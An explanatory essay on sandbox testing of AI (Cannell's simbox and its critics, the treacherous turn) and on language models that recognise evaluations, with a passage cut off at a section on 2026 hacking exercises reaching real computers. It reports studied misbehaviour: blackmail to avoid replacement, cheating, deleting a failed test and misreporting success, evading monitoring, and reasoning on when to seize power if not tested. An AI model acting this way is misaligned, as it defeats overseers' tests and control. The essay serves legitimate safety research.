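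The philosopher David Chalmers described one version in a talk. According to *The leakproof singularity* (2009), he thought simulated evolution in a virtual world was both the most plausible and the safest route to AI far beyond human intelligence. One of his rules was "no red pills", after the pill in *The Matrix* that shows the hero his world is a simulation. In *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes*, Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes about AI and the brain, called his own early version "the Matrix in reverse". His AIs would believe, with good reason, that they were human, and would not try to escape because it would never have occurred to them that they were confined.

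In 2022, Cannell set out a detailed plan for testing general AI in a sealed virtual world, which he called a simbox, short for simulation sandbox, in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*. He argued that engineers already simulate nuclear weapons instead of exploding them, and that powerful AI is probably far more dangerous. But the nuclear simulations rely on data from more than a thousand real explosions, and no comparable data exist for general AI.

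### How a simbox would work

A simbox tests an agent's design, meaning the structure of its neural network and the rules by which it learns. Each agent starts knowing almost nothing and grows up among other agents, with whom it must cooperate and compete to survive. The simplest simbox could be a text adventure, in which agents type what they want to do and a language model describes what happens. Later ones might resemble *Minecraft*, and the most advanced would be as detailed as the world in *The Matrix*. As in a video game, the program would compute only what the agents were observing.

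Cannell expects young agents to be selfish. They would first seek empowerment, the ability to influence their own future, because it helps with almost any later goal and so gives them a reason to learn. To get on with others, they would also need to learn to predict what others want. A good design would then connect those predictions to the agent's own goals, so that the adult agent wants others to get what they want. If this change happens too early, the agent may not learn enough about the world or about others, and if it happens too late, the agent may already be powerful and selfish. Cannell considers this timing the central difficulty, which is a large part of why he wants to try so many designs.

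Developers would score each design on its ability and on its care for other agents. They would steer agents into situations where their choices matter to others, and panels of human judges would rate the agents' behavior. Simpler AI programs could learn to predict these ratings, so developers could score far more runs. The judges could also search the agents' memories and read their thoughts. The agents would never know about the ratings, so they could not learn to please the judges.

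The most promising designs would face a final test in which one agent wins power over its world. The winner might then have to choose whether to give up its own life to revive and empower everyone else, or to keep power forever while the others stay dead. Developers could also copy the losers out of several finished worlds and ask them which winner's world they would like to be revived in.

The agents would normally live and die in the simbox. Developers would take out only the best design and use it to train a new agent in the real world. But Cannell allows developers to move a whole trained agent out if the likely benefit is large enough compared with the risk.

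Choosing the best of many scored designs brings back the optimiser's curse, since a design can win because the judges misread it. Peter McCluskey, who reviewed the proposal in *LOVE in a simbox* (2022), suggests that agents that learn altruism as people do will probably also learn to look altruistic, because that wins them allies. The search would then reward both real and apparent altruism, and the judges might struggle to tell them apart. Reading the agents' thoughts would help, but McCluskey doubts that an agent's inner monologue would translate readily into English.

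### Why the world would have magic

Cannell wants worlds that are pre-modern or run on magic, so agents would have no words for "computer" or "simulation". Their senses would suit the physics of their world, so an agent raised in a cartoon world would have no more reason to believe in ours than we have to believe in one with four dimensions of space. He adds that intelligence is dangerous only when combined with knowledge. An Einstein born in a village in 400 BC would more likely have become a farmer, or at best a Plato.

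Developers still want to know how good an agent would be at inventing technology, and what it would do with the results. They can test both by using magic in place of technology. Working out how spells combine is a hard puzzle that agents have practical reasons to solve, and a spell can have the effect of a nuclear weapon without requiring a uranium industry. Magic also lets a whole history of invention fit into a short simulation.

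### What it would cost

Cannell argued that simboxes could be cheap. If developers do all N training runs needed to find a good design in simboxes, they need one more run in the real world, so they pay for N + 1 runs instead of N. He estimated the cost of the extra run by assuming a brain-sized network performing 10¹⁶ operations a second for 10⁹ seconds, or about 30 years of experience. He priced the resulting 10²⁵ operations at less than $10 million in 2022.

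The proposal assumes that an agent can learn as much in a fantasy world as it could from the internet. One critic objected that the internet is readily available only because billions of people have already written it, and that developers of a sealed world would have to simulate a society for long enough to produce its own knowledge. Cannell replied that agents need perhaps 20 years of experience, which many copies can gather in parallel, and cited a program that learned to play *Minecraft* from about ten years' worth of play. But OpenAI trained that program on videos of human players, which a sealed world would not have.

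Computer memory is another limit. Cannell estimates that 1,000 graphics processors could run between 100 and 1,000 agents at once, but only if the agents share most of their skills, concepts and memories. A thousand near-copies give much less evidence than a thousand separate agents because, as with warheads of one design, a flaw in what they share will affect them all. Cannell would spread the copies over many worlds so that they seldom meet, and he accepts that too much sharing would produce a hive mind.

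He also thinks the agents may deserve moral concern, since they would have lives and preferences and would die for the sake of a test. He suggests reducing or faking their pain where possible, and storing their minds so somebody can revive them later. He estimates that one mind would take up roughly 10 terabytes, which cost about $100 a year to store.

### From a village to the whole world

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, strongly favours sandbox tests but doesn't think they are enough. He worries that the same starting code could grow into a well-behaved agent in the sandbox and a dangerous one in the real world. The real-world agent would learn from different experiences and have options that no simulated agent had.

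Cannell answered that developers would test each design in many different worlds, and that caring about others does not depend on the details of physics. A weapons code must get the physics right, but an agent could be kind in a world with quite different physical laws. He also pointed out that human genes have changed little in 2,000 years, and people love one another about as much as they did then.

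The comparison with genes shows that one design can produce kindness in very different surroundings, though it doesn't do so reliably. The same genes have produced people who care for their neighbours and people who enslave foreigners, and often the same person has done both. No human has ever had the power over everyone else that the final test is about.

Byrnes also doubts that "help other agents" is as simple a rule as it sounds. A simple animatronic robot gives him a strong impression of having a will of its own, although it has none. An AI that devoted itself to empowering such robots would be making a serious mistake, and a simbox would reveal the mistake only if someone had thought to include objects that seem to have a will but don't.

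McCluskey thinks a small simulated village would be enough to expose many kinds of psychopathy, but that testing how an agent treats outsiders would take a larger population. He also worries that an agent in a world with few resources will be less ambitious than it would be in ours. An agent that could never own more than a few fields has little to gain from betraying its neighbours. To avoid this, the simulated world would have to appear to offer vast resources, and the program might have to shut down when an agent tried to use them.

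### Potions that make an agent cleverer

An agent in the real world might also change by improving itself. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers sets out a 1965 argument by the statistician I. J. Good. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design a still better machine, and so on.

A critic of Cannell's proposal asked how a simbox could test what happens when an agent becomes smarter, for example by brewing a potion that makes it twice as clever. To make the potion work, the developers could give the agent more computing power, but the first general AIs will probably use nearly all that is available. They could instead give it a better learning algorithm, but if they knew of one, they would already have used it.

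Cannell replied that the brain is already close to the limit of efficiency, so an AI that matched it would have little room to improve its algorithms. If there were room, developers could add each newly discovered algorithm to the next simbox, or use a potion to upgrade an agent halfway through a run. The critic agreed that explosive improvement was unlikely, but didn't think anyone had ruled it out.

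Developers can partly answer the objection by starting an agent with a handicap and removing it later. This would show how the agent behaves when it suddenly becomes much cleverer than its neighbours, which may matter most, but not how an agent thinks at a level that no agent has reached. The objection is therefore serious if self-improvement can be fast and go far, but fairly minor if Cannell is right about the brain.

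### The first real use is still a first try

AI safety researchers often talk about the first critical try, the first time a mistake would be too large to recover from. Cannell's critics argue that a simbox cannot remove it. If the simulated agents are less capable than the real one will be, the real one may behave in ways that nobody has seen. If they are equally capable, the developers have to contain them successfully the first time, because, unlike a model aircraft that fails in a wind tunnel, the agents could escape and do catastrophic damage.

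Cannell considers escape implausible, because an agent that doesn't know it is in a simulation can't plan to leave it, any more than we can plan to leave our universe. McCluskey is fairly confident that researchers could prevent escapes if that were their top priority, but moderately worried about what happens when they trade it off against other goals. Even a perfectly sealed simulation has to let its results out, and unlike the results from Drexler's sealed laboratories, these could include messages meant to persuade the developers. McCluskey doubts that a simulated agent would have enough computing power or know enough about us to persuade them.

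Cannell's answer about the final training run is less convincing. He says that once developers have a good design, using it in reality mostly means running the same code. But the code would then learn from our world instead of a fantasy one, and most of what an agent wants and knows would come from that learning. The simbox runs would be good evidence about the final run only if agents of the same design had turned out very similar in very different worlds.

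### The treacherous turn

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom criticized the idea of watching an AI in a sandbox and releasing it if it behaves well. An AI with harmful goals would also have a reason to behave well, because it would want to be released. It would cooperate while it was weak, then pursue its own goals once it was strong enough that nobody could stop it. Bostrom called this change the treacherous turn.

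The test becomes less reliable as agents get better at recognising it, although the results may seem to improve. Suppose developers test 100 agents, half of them caring and half selfish, and the test exposes 80 per cent of the selfish ones. Sixty agents pass, and ten of those, or 17 per cent, are selfish. Now suppose the selfish agents are cleverer and the test exposes only 10 per cent of them. Ninety-five agents pass, and 45 of those, or 47 per cent, are selfish. Because the pass rate has risen from 60 to 95 per cent, the developers may conclude that cleverer agents are safer.

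An AI can behave well in testing and become harmful later without deceiving anyone. Bostrom imagines an AI whose only goal is to make its sponsor happy. For a long time the best way to do this is to be helpful. Then the AI becomes clever enough to see that it could put electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. It had not thought of this during testing, so it had hidden nothing from its testers. Reading its thoughts at that stage would not have helped, though it might well have exposed an AI that was lying.

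A reply in *Closing the feedback loop on AI safety research* argues against making simulation a top priority because an AI could infer that it was in a simulation and deceive its testers by behaving differently there. Cannell's answer is to keep the agent ignorant. He argues that an agent that has never thought of being in a test has no reason to act differently for the testers, so they can see what it really wants.

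Agents can suspect a test without knowing about computers, though. If they believe that a god will judge them after death, they have a selfish reason to be kind, and the people running the test learn little about their real motives. Cannell thinks this is a bigger problem than escape, because so many human societies have developed similar beliefs. He would design worlds whose religions either don't judge the dead or judge them on something irrelevant. The Aztecs, for example, had a paradise for people who died by drowning or lightning. McCluskey thinks Cannell overestimates how closely AIs will resemble people, and that a religion like Christianity needs a larger population than a simbox could support.

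Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticised nearly the opposite plan, which is to make an AI permanently unsure whether it is still in training. Say the AI puts the probability that it is in a test at q. Behaving well is worth B to it either way. Seizing power is worth G if the world is real, and nothing in a test, because the developers will shut it down. It will seize power if

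(1 − q)G > B.

If G is 100 times B, the AI behaves well only while it is at least 99 per cent sure that it is in a test. Soares argued that a superintelligent AI would be far less sure than that once it reached the real world, because this would be the first place it had seen that was large enough to explain where it and its makers came from, and the first with far more computing power than the AI itself. To test whether it was in the real world, the AI could make a clever trade on a stock market and see whether millions of intelligent people reacted. It could also use the computing power it seemed to have to factor a very large number, then multiply the factors to check the answer.

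McCluskey finds this far-fetched for an agent in a simbox, because the agent would not have the computing power to tell a real stock market from a fake one. He may be right, but Soares's argument is mainly about an agent that has already left the simbox. Such an agent doesn't need to have recognised any of its tests, because it could behave well wherever it is until it sees something that no simulator could fake.

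The simbox avoids this as long as developers take only the design out of it. But the new agent they train in the real world will learn about computers, tests and Bostrom's argument. The treacherous turn will then be a problem again for any checks they run on the agent before giving it power, and they can learn from the simbox only what earlier agents of that design were like.

### Hiding our world or learning about it

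A developer has to decide how closely a simbox should resemble our world. An agent in a simulated village with magic has almost no clue that it is in a simulation, but its kindness there is weak evidence of how it would run a power grid or trade with a billion strangers. A copy of the present day would test those things directly, but it would also contain computers, video games and news stories about AI, and an agent could learn from them what it is.

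A pass is informative only if the agent is unaware of the test and its behaviour carries over to our world. If the chance of the first is h, and the chance of the second given the first is r, the chance of both is h × r. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the village has h = 0.95 and r = 0.3, and the modern copy has h = 0.3 and r = 0.95. Both give about 29 per cent. A world halfway between them would be much better, at 49 per cent, if h and r were both 0.7. But a few clues might be enough to reveal the test, and a few missing technologies enough to stop the behaviour carrying over. If h and r were both 0.4 as a result, the chance would be only 16 per cent. Nobody has measured h or r for any simbox, so nobody knows whether a compromise would help.

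Adding magic to the virtual world is an attempt to escape the trade-off. In a discussion of *A way to make solving alignment 10,000 times easier*, one participant asked what tests in a world without programming could show about an AI's behaviour once it could program. Another answered that a system of magic could include programming without mentioning computers. But if spells can do everything that programs can, a clever enough agent could use them to simulate a small world, and then wonder whether its own world is simulated. Cannell would prevent this by giving the simbox a physics in which minds are separate from matter and nothing can compute. His agents would then never encounter computing, the technology through which an AI is most likely to gain power in our world.

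Developers could use both kinds of world and reject any design that behaves badly in either, but if a design behaves well in both, it is hard to tell why. The villager may have been kind because it had no way to gain much power, and the modern agent because it knew that people were watching.

### Models that have read the internet

Language models don't meet Cannell's condition of ignorance, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including computer science, the plot of *The Matrix*, research on how to test AI systems and, very probably, Cannell's proposal. In 2022 Cannell thought transformers, the networks behind language models, were unlikely to lead to general AI in their existing form. He expected general AI to come from brain-like agents that learned in ever richer games. Since then, language models have become the most capable general AI systems, and researchers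 have found that they often recognise when they are being tested.

Such a model would still know about the modern world if it were put in a simulated medieval village. It could play a villager, but it would know what a role-playing game is, and it might share its bread because a good character in a story would. Cannell's simplest simbox, the text adventure, would have this problem if its players, like its narrator, were language models.

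A developer could instead train a new model only on text that never mentions computers. Old books would be the obvious source, but there are far fewer of them than modern texts, and the model would lack most of the knowledge that makes current ones useful. To make the design useful, the developer would have to retrain it on modern text, which raises Byrnes's worry again. Deleting words such as "computer" from modern text would not be enough, since a capable model could use what people wrote about their jobs, banks and children's hobbies to work out much of what was missing.

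### Testing the training process

In the talk *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, Adam Kalai, who works on safety at OpenAI, proposes testing the alignment process instead of the finished AI. This process is the code that trains a model and is meant to give it good aims. Developers would run the code from scratch in many simulated environments, each with its own artificial training data and simulated inhabitants. It might produce a language model in one environment and a chess player in another, and one environment might be set on Mars. Kalai had not yet written up the idea when he gave the talk.

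Each environment would have a small program that tests whether the AI has failed, for example by checking whether everyone has died. A rule such as "don't kill everyone" is hard to test in the real world, but researchers can run a simulation for years to see whether a model breaks it.

By the rule of three, if a process ran in 300 random environments without failing, we could be 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than 1 per cent of such environments. Each run includes training a model from scratch. Even at Cannell's figure of $10 million a run, 300 runs would cost $3 billion. Lowering the limit to 0.01 per cent would take 30,000 runs and cost $300 billion.

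The calculation also assumes that the developer chose the process before the test. A process that fails in 1 per cent of environments has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test of 300 environments. If developers tried 100 such processes, about five would pass. For the same reason, Cannell's search through many designs would need a final test in fresh worlds.

Kalai admits that the guarantee covers only environments from the same distribution, while the real world is what matters. Developers would have to choose a range of environments so broad that the real world could plausibly be one of them. He argues that this is safer than a single careful copy of our world, which offers no guarantee if it is inaccurate. That seems right, but the same people would probably build all the environments and may leave the same things out of every one, as happened with the two smart-home simulators.

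Kalai's environments can contain computers and AI, so the proposal does not need agents to be ignorant of them, whereas Cannell's does. But if a model can tell when it is in a simulation, it can behave well in all 300 environments and badly in the real world.

### Proof instead of trial

David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, proposes checking an AI's plans against a model of the world instead of raising an agent inside one. The AI would run on a physically sealed computer and could only suggest plans. Another part of the system would hold a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a precise statement of what must not happen. Nobody would carry out a plan without a proof that, according to the model, it is safe, or at least that its risk is below a set limit.

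A water tank shows how a proof differs from a trial. The tank holds 100 litres, and between 0 and 3 litres flow in every minute. A controller checks the level once a minute. If the level is 80 litres or more, it runs a pump that removes 5 litres over the next minute, so the level falls by at least 2 litres. If the level is below 80, it leaves the pump off, and the water can't rise above 83 before the next check. A tank that starts below 80 therefore never goes above 83. This proof covers every pattern of inflow, whereas a simulator could try a million patterns and still miss the one that matters.

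Dalrymple doesn't have to deceive the AI about where it is, because the proof doesn't depend on the AI's motives. A treacherous AI could suggest a harmful plan, but no one would use it without a proof that it was safe. This is an advantage over the simbox, where safety depends on whether the agent's good behaviour is sincere.

The proof only covers the model, though. If a storm brings 6 litres a minute, the real tank gains a litre every minute with the pump running and eventually overflows. A modeller can allow for a wider range of inflows, but then fewer plans will pass. An AI that searches for plans will tend to find any gap between the model and the world, as Sims's swimmers did, even if it means no harm. A malicious AI would look for such gaps on purpose.

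A model of a tank needs only a few numbers, while a plan to protect a country from a pandemic would need a model of viruses, hospitals and people. Dalrymple wants only a rough model of the world that is reliable about the dangers in question. Even so, one reader guessed that building it would take closer to 60 years than 6. Another thought the rigour he was asking for was unattainable, and said they would settle for about 80 per cent confidence from testing the AI in a variety of rougher simulated worlds.

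## Language models that recognise a test

Developers often test a language model by putting it in a staged situation, such as an invented company with invented emails, and counting how often it misbehaves. Models can often tell that the situation is staged. Researchers call a model's belief that it is being tested, whether right or wrong, evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better whenever it suspects a test, its score makes it look safer than it is. Bostrom's treacherous turn is the extreme case of this. But a model can also suspect a test and behave the same, so researchers need to measure separately how often a model recognises tests and how much that changes its behaviour.

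### Asking, reading and looking inside

The easiest way to measure whether models recognise tests is to ask them. In May 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models how likely each was to come from a test. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. The score is the chance of rating a randomly chosen example from a test as more likely to be from a test than a randomly chosen example from real use, so guessing would score 0.5.

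Later models were better at recognising tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (OpenAI, June 2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2 at work to a fresh copy of the model. The copy recognised at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts in each of six groups of tests, and mistook only 5.4 per cent of ordinary ChatGPT conversations for tests. Many of the clues were crude, such as an exam-style question or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution". Some of the mistakes were understandable, because the users were trying out the model for fun or asking for help with schoolwork.

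Asking a model whether it is being tested suggests the idea, so a model that can spot a test when asked may never do so unprompted while it works. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had models work as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examines their ability to tell tests from real use separately from their tendency to do so without being asked.

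Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers can have a second model search this text for remarks about being tested, to find out whether the first model thinks about tests unprompted. In 2025 Anthropic found such remarks in about 13 per cent of its automated tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Williams and colleagues found them in 26.8 per cent of GPT-5.2's runs on tests for scheming (secretly working against its instructions), but in only 1.2 per cent of its runs on tests that tempted it to cheat. When asked, GPT-5.2 could recognise nearly all the tests of both kinds.

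The count also depends on what the second model looks for. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) uses "metagaming" for a broader habit of reasoning about how somebody will check or grade the work. By that measure, the figures for the same two groups of tests were 62 and 76 per cent. A change in a model's style can also affect the count. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, mentioned tests about 30 per cent more often than its predecessor, but Anthropic attributed this mainly to more refusals and a new way of phrasing them, according to the notes in *Evaluation Awareness*.

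A more serious weakness is that a model can notice something without writing it down. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote no working when it solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Noticing that all the emails in an invented company have the same timestamp takes far less thought than solving those problems.

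Researchers can also look at a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They can average the activations for texts that are obviously tests and subtract the average for texts that obviously aren't. The result is a pattern that roughly stands for "this is a test", and researchers can check how strongly it appears in a new situation. Other tools translate activations into ordinary words. Anthropic used such a tool and found that Mythos Preview represented itself as being under test, without saying so, in about 29 per cent of test sessions, according to akulakov's *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*.

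These methods can detect that a model recognises a test even when its output doesn't mention it, but the translation may be wrong. The pattern may also represent something that usually accompanies tests, such as tidy formatting or the tone of an exam question. An investigator who finds the pattern in a real conversation can't be sure whether it indicates that the model suspected a test or only that the questions were numbered.

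### Ninety-six per cent

By the end of 2026, it had become normal in some tests for models to recognise that they were being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. "Considered" covers passing thoughts as well as firm conclusions, so the figure doesn't show how often the model was sure or acted on the thought.

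Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2, 43 per cent, is the share of transcripts in which the model's recognition of a test was judged to be linked to a particular choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with tools for reading activations reviewed each transcript, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more required such a link. Three earlier Claude models had reached that score in 32 to 36 per cent of transcripts. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't say whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that, a reader can't tell whether to trust the other safety results more or less.

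OpenAI also says that each new generation of its models more often suspects that it is being tested, according to SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within a few months.

*Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 so aware of being tested that the company didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Recognition can also spoil tests of ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which web-search test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

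### Does recognition change behaviour?

In June 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues published an experiment with Anthropic in which a model at an invented company learned that an executive planned to replace it. The model could blackmail him to prevent this. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that the situation was a test.

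The gap is large, but it doesn't prove that the recognition caused the restraint. Researchers didn't control whether the model believed it was being tested, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways too. For instance, thinking longer might have made the model both more likely to suspect a test and more likely to show restraint. To test whether recognition is the cause, researchers have to change it while keeping everything else the same.

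One way to measure how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour is to edit its reasoning. In September 2025 Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from its user. The rate of these actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent across a set of tests, but o3 often reasoned about being tested. When the researchers removed those remarks from its reasoning, its covert behaviour increased, as one of them says in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. They found that awareness of being tested reduced the behaviour, so some of the fall to 0.4 per cent may have come from o3 recognising the tests, and the improvement in real use could be smaller. The edit may understate the effect, because o3 could still see the scenario and work out again that it was a test.

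Researchers can also use steering, which changes a model's activations while it works, to weaken the pattern for "this is a test". When Anthropic did this to Mythos Preview, the model cooperated more with misuse and was slightly more deceptive. The change was consistent but not dramatic, according to akulakov. Steering can disturb other parts of a model's thinking, so a fair experiment also has to show that pushing the activations in random directions has a weaker effect.

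To check whether steering works, Tim Hua and colleagues (2025) taught a model to add a certain kind of note to its computer code only when it believed it was being tested. Steering then made the model write code as if it were in real use, even when there was an obvious sign of a test. That is encouraging, but the behaviour was harmless and the researchers had put it there themselves. A model that had learned to hide something during ordinary training might represent tests in a way that makes steering harder.

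The simplest experiment is to tell the model that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that adding one sentence to a task, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 per cent. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose cheating fell from 57 to 53 per cent. This task contained a deliberate opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 still cheated on a programming task whose loophole was accidental, so its good record on planted traps may owe a lot to recognising them. peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took a couple of days and used the change of wording that had looked most telling in earlier experiments.

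In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared how agents on long tasks react to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests, so the tests made them look less safe than they were in real use.

Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a very large one. SEIKOURI reports that GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 92 per cent of the time when told that the test checked whether it respected warnings, and 18 per cent of the time when told that the test checked whether it could resist prompt injection. A model on guard against hidden instructions may well mistake a real warning for a trick and ignore it.

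This might also explain why peralice's sentence worked on Fable 5.2 when OpenAI's plain announcement had no effect. The sentence mentioned agent behaviour, which was a strong hint about what the graders wanted. But the experiments used different models and tasks, so the difference in results may simply come from the models.

### What a low failure rate can hide

Suppose a model recognises 96 per cent of its tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves in 10 per cent of the rest. If a is the share of tests it recognises, m₁ its rate of misbehaviour in those and m₀ its rate in the others, the test shows

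a × m₁ + (1 − a) × m₀ = 0.96 × 0 + 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.004,

or 0.4 per cent. The rate among unrecognised situations is 25 times as high. If the model never suspects a test in real use, and if the tests it failed to recognise resemble real use, it will misbehave 10 per cent of the time after release.

None of these assumptions is safe. AISI's 96 per cent measures how often Mythos 5.2 thought it might be in a test, and nobody has shown that it always behaves well when it thinks so. If a model misbehaved in even 5 per cent of recognised tests, the measured rate would be 5.2 per cent, which would warn the developer. Models also suspect tests in real use. If a model did so in a fifth of real conversations, and always behaved well in those, its real rate of misbehaviour would be 8 per cent instead of 10. The unrecognised tests may also be unrepresentative, since some may have gone unnoticed only because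 they were short and offered little temptation.

A developer could try to avoid the problem by counting only the tests the model didn't recognise. That leaves 40 of the 1,000 tests, with four failures, so the 95 per cent interval for the true failure rate runs from about 3 to 24 per cent. Even if none of the 40 had failed, the rule of three would put the upper limit at 7.5 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent if the developer counted all 1,000. The developer would also have to identify every test the model recognised, including those where its output doesn't mention this.

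A test can also overstate how often a model misbehaves. A model that thinks nothing is real may do something harmful because it believes there is nobody to harm. If it misbehaves in 20 per cent of the 96 per cent of tests it recognises, and in 1 per cent of the others, the measured rate is about 19 per cent, although the rate in situations it takes for real is only 1 per cent. The developer also cannot assume that such behaviour will stay inside the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Claude models breaking into real systems after testers told them they were in a simulation.

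### Making tests more lifelike

One remedy is to score each scenario for realism and rewrite or drop the ones that look staged. Anthropic does this in Petri, a free tool in which one model invents situations and plays the user and the tools for the model under test. Version 2.0, from 2026, added a check on how realistic the invented material looks. But the score depends on which model gives it, and a scenario that seems real to one generation of models can look staged to the next.

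Williams and colleagues at OpenAI instead start from real conversations between users and an existing model, with identifying details removed. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, have the model awaiting release write the next reply, and have another model grade it. As with Waymo's recorded drives, the rest of the conversation no longer fits once the new model replies differently, so the team generates only one reply per conversation. In preliminary experiments, longer simulations had not noticeably improved the results.

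By this method, the signs of awareness in GPT-5.2 almost matched those in real use:

| Measure | Real use | Rebuilt conversations | Tests for scheming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like a test, when a copy of the model is asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% |
| Reasoning about how someone will check the work | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% |

The rebuilt conversations produced slightly less suspicion than real ones. A comment on *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating* suggests this is because tools sometimes fail in live use, and the model then treats the failure as possibly staged.

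Agents are harder to test this way because they run programs and change files, which an unreleased model can't safely do on live systems. OpenAI therefore had a language model simulate the tools, as in ToolEmu, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. It then showed another model a real continuation and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. At first, that model mistakenly picked the simulated one only 11.6 per cent of the time.

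The researchers improved the simulation by giving the model that played the tools access to the original session, a copy of the code as it stood that day, a collection of past replies from real tools, and read-only network services. The judge then chose the simulated continuation 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected if it couldn't tell the difference. The judge was GPT-5.4, and a more capable model might still be able to tell.

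### Forecasts checked after release

Developers can use tests built from real use to forecast how often a model will misbehave, then check the forecast once the model is released. Williams and colleagues did this for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden sexual content and lying to users about tool use. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the rates in real use. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, both released in late 2025, they worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted.

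Across the three models, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale, but many were wrong by a factor of two to five. The correlation can be high despite errors of this size because some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times as common as others, so the forecasts can still put them in roughly the right order.

Among kinds of forbidden content whose rate had changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, a collection of prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in seven.

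Overall, the simulation predicted GPT-5.4's actual rates no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. That assumption was closer for 9 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed a lot, which are the cases a developer most wants to know about, but nobody can tell in advance which cases those will be.

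The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, they ran GPT-5.4 on conversations that users had already had with it. The largest errors remained, so they came mostly from differences between the test system and the live one, not from changes in what users asked. The team estimates that without those differences, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5.

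Researchers outside OpenAI can't use its private conversations, so the team also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Using WildChat, the team picked the better-behaved of two models 64 per cent of the time, which is useful but not far above chance.

These rates come from chat, and agents may behave differently. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of evading monitoring in about 2 per cent and of misrepresenting success in about the same share. One agent deleted a test it had failed to update, then told the user it had converted the tests.

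Like the paired robot trials, a sample of conversations will usually miss rare disasters. Williams and colleagues suggest choosing more of the conversations likely to cause trouble, then correcting the estimate for this. That would help with rare requests, but if a new model can do something that no earlier model could, the old conversations may never prompt it to do so.

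## Hacking exercises that reached real computers in 2026

During hacking exercises in 2026, several models attacked computers belonging to real companies and people, often after writing that everything around them was simulated. This mistake is nearly the opposite of recognising a test, which may lead a model to behave better than it would in real use.

### Why testers ask models to hack

A cyber range is an artificial computer network built for attack and defence exercises. In a typical exercise, called capture the flag, testers hide a piece of information (the flag) on one machine and ask an AI model to break in and retrieve it. Before releasing a model, developers use ranges to find out how much it could help a criminal.

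Released models come with classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests. Testers usually switch these off because they want to measure what the model itself can do, and the classifiers would end the exercise almost at once. When Anthropic later ran three of its classifiers on the records of such exercises, all three triggered before the end of the instructions. Without classifiers, only the model's safety training and the sandbox keep an attack from reaching real computers.

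Ranges are often easier to attack than real networks. When UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off a security alarm, so the institute couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. Testers therefore want more realistic ranges, and one way to make them more realistic was to let models use the internet, as a human attacker would.

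### Seven runs that left the exercise

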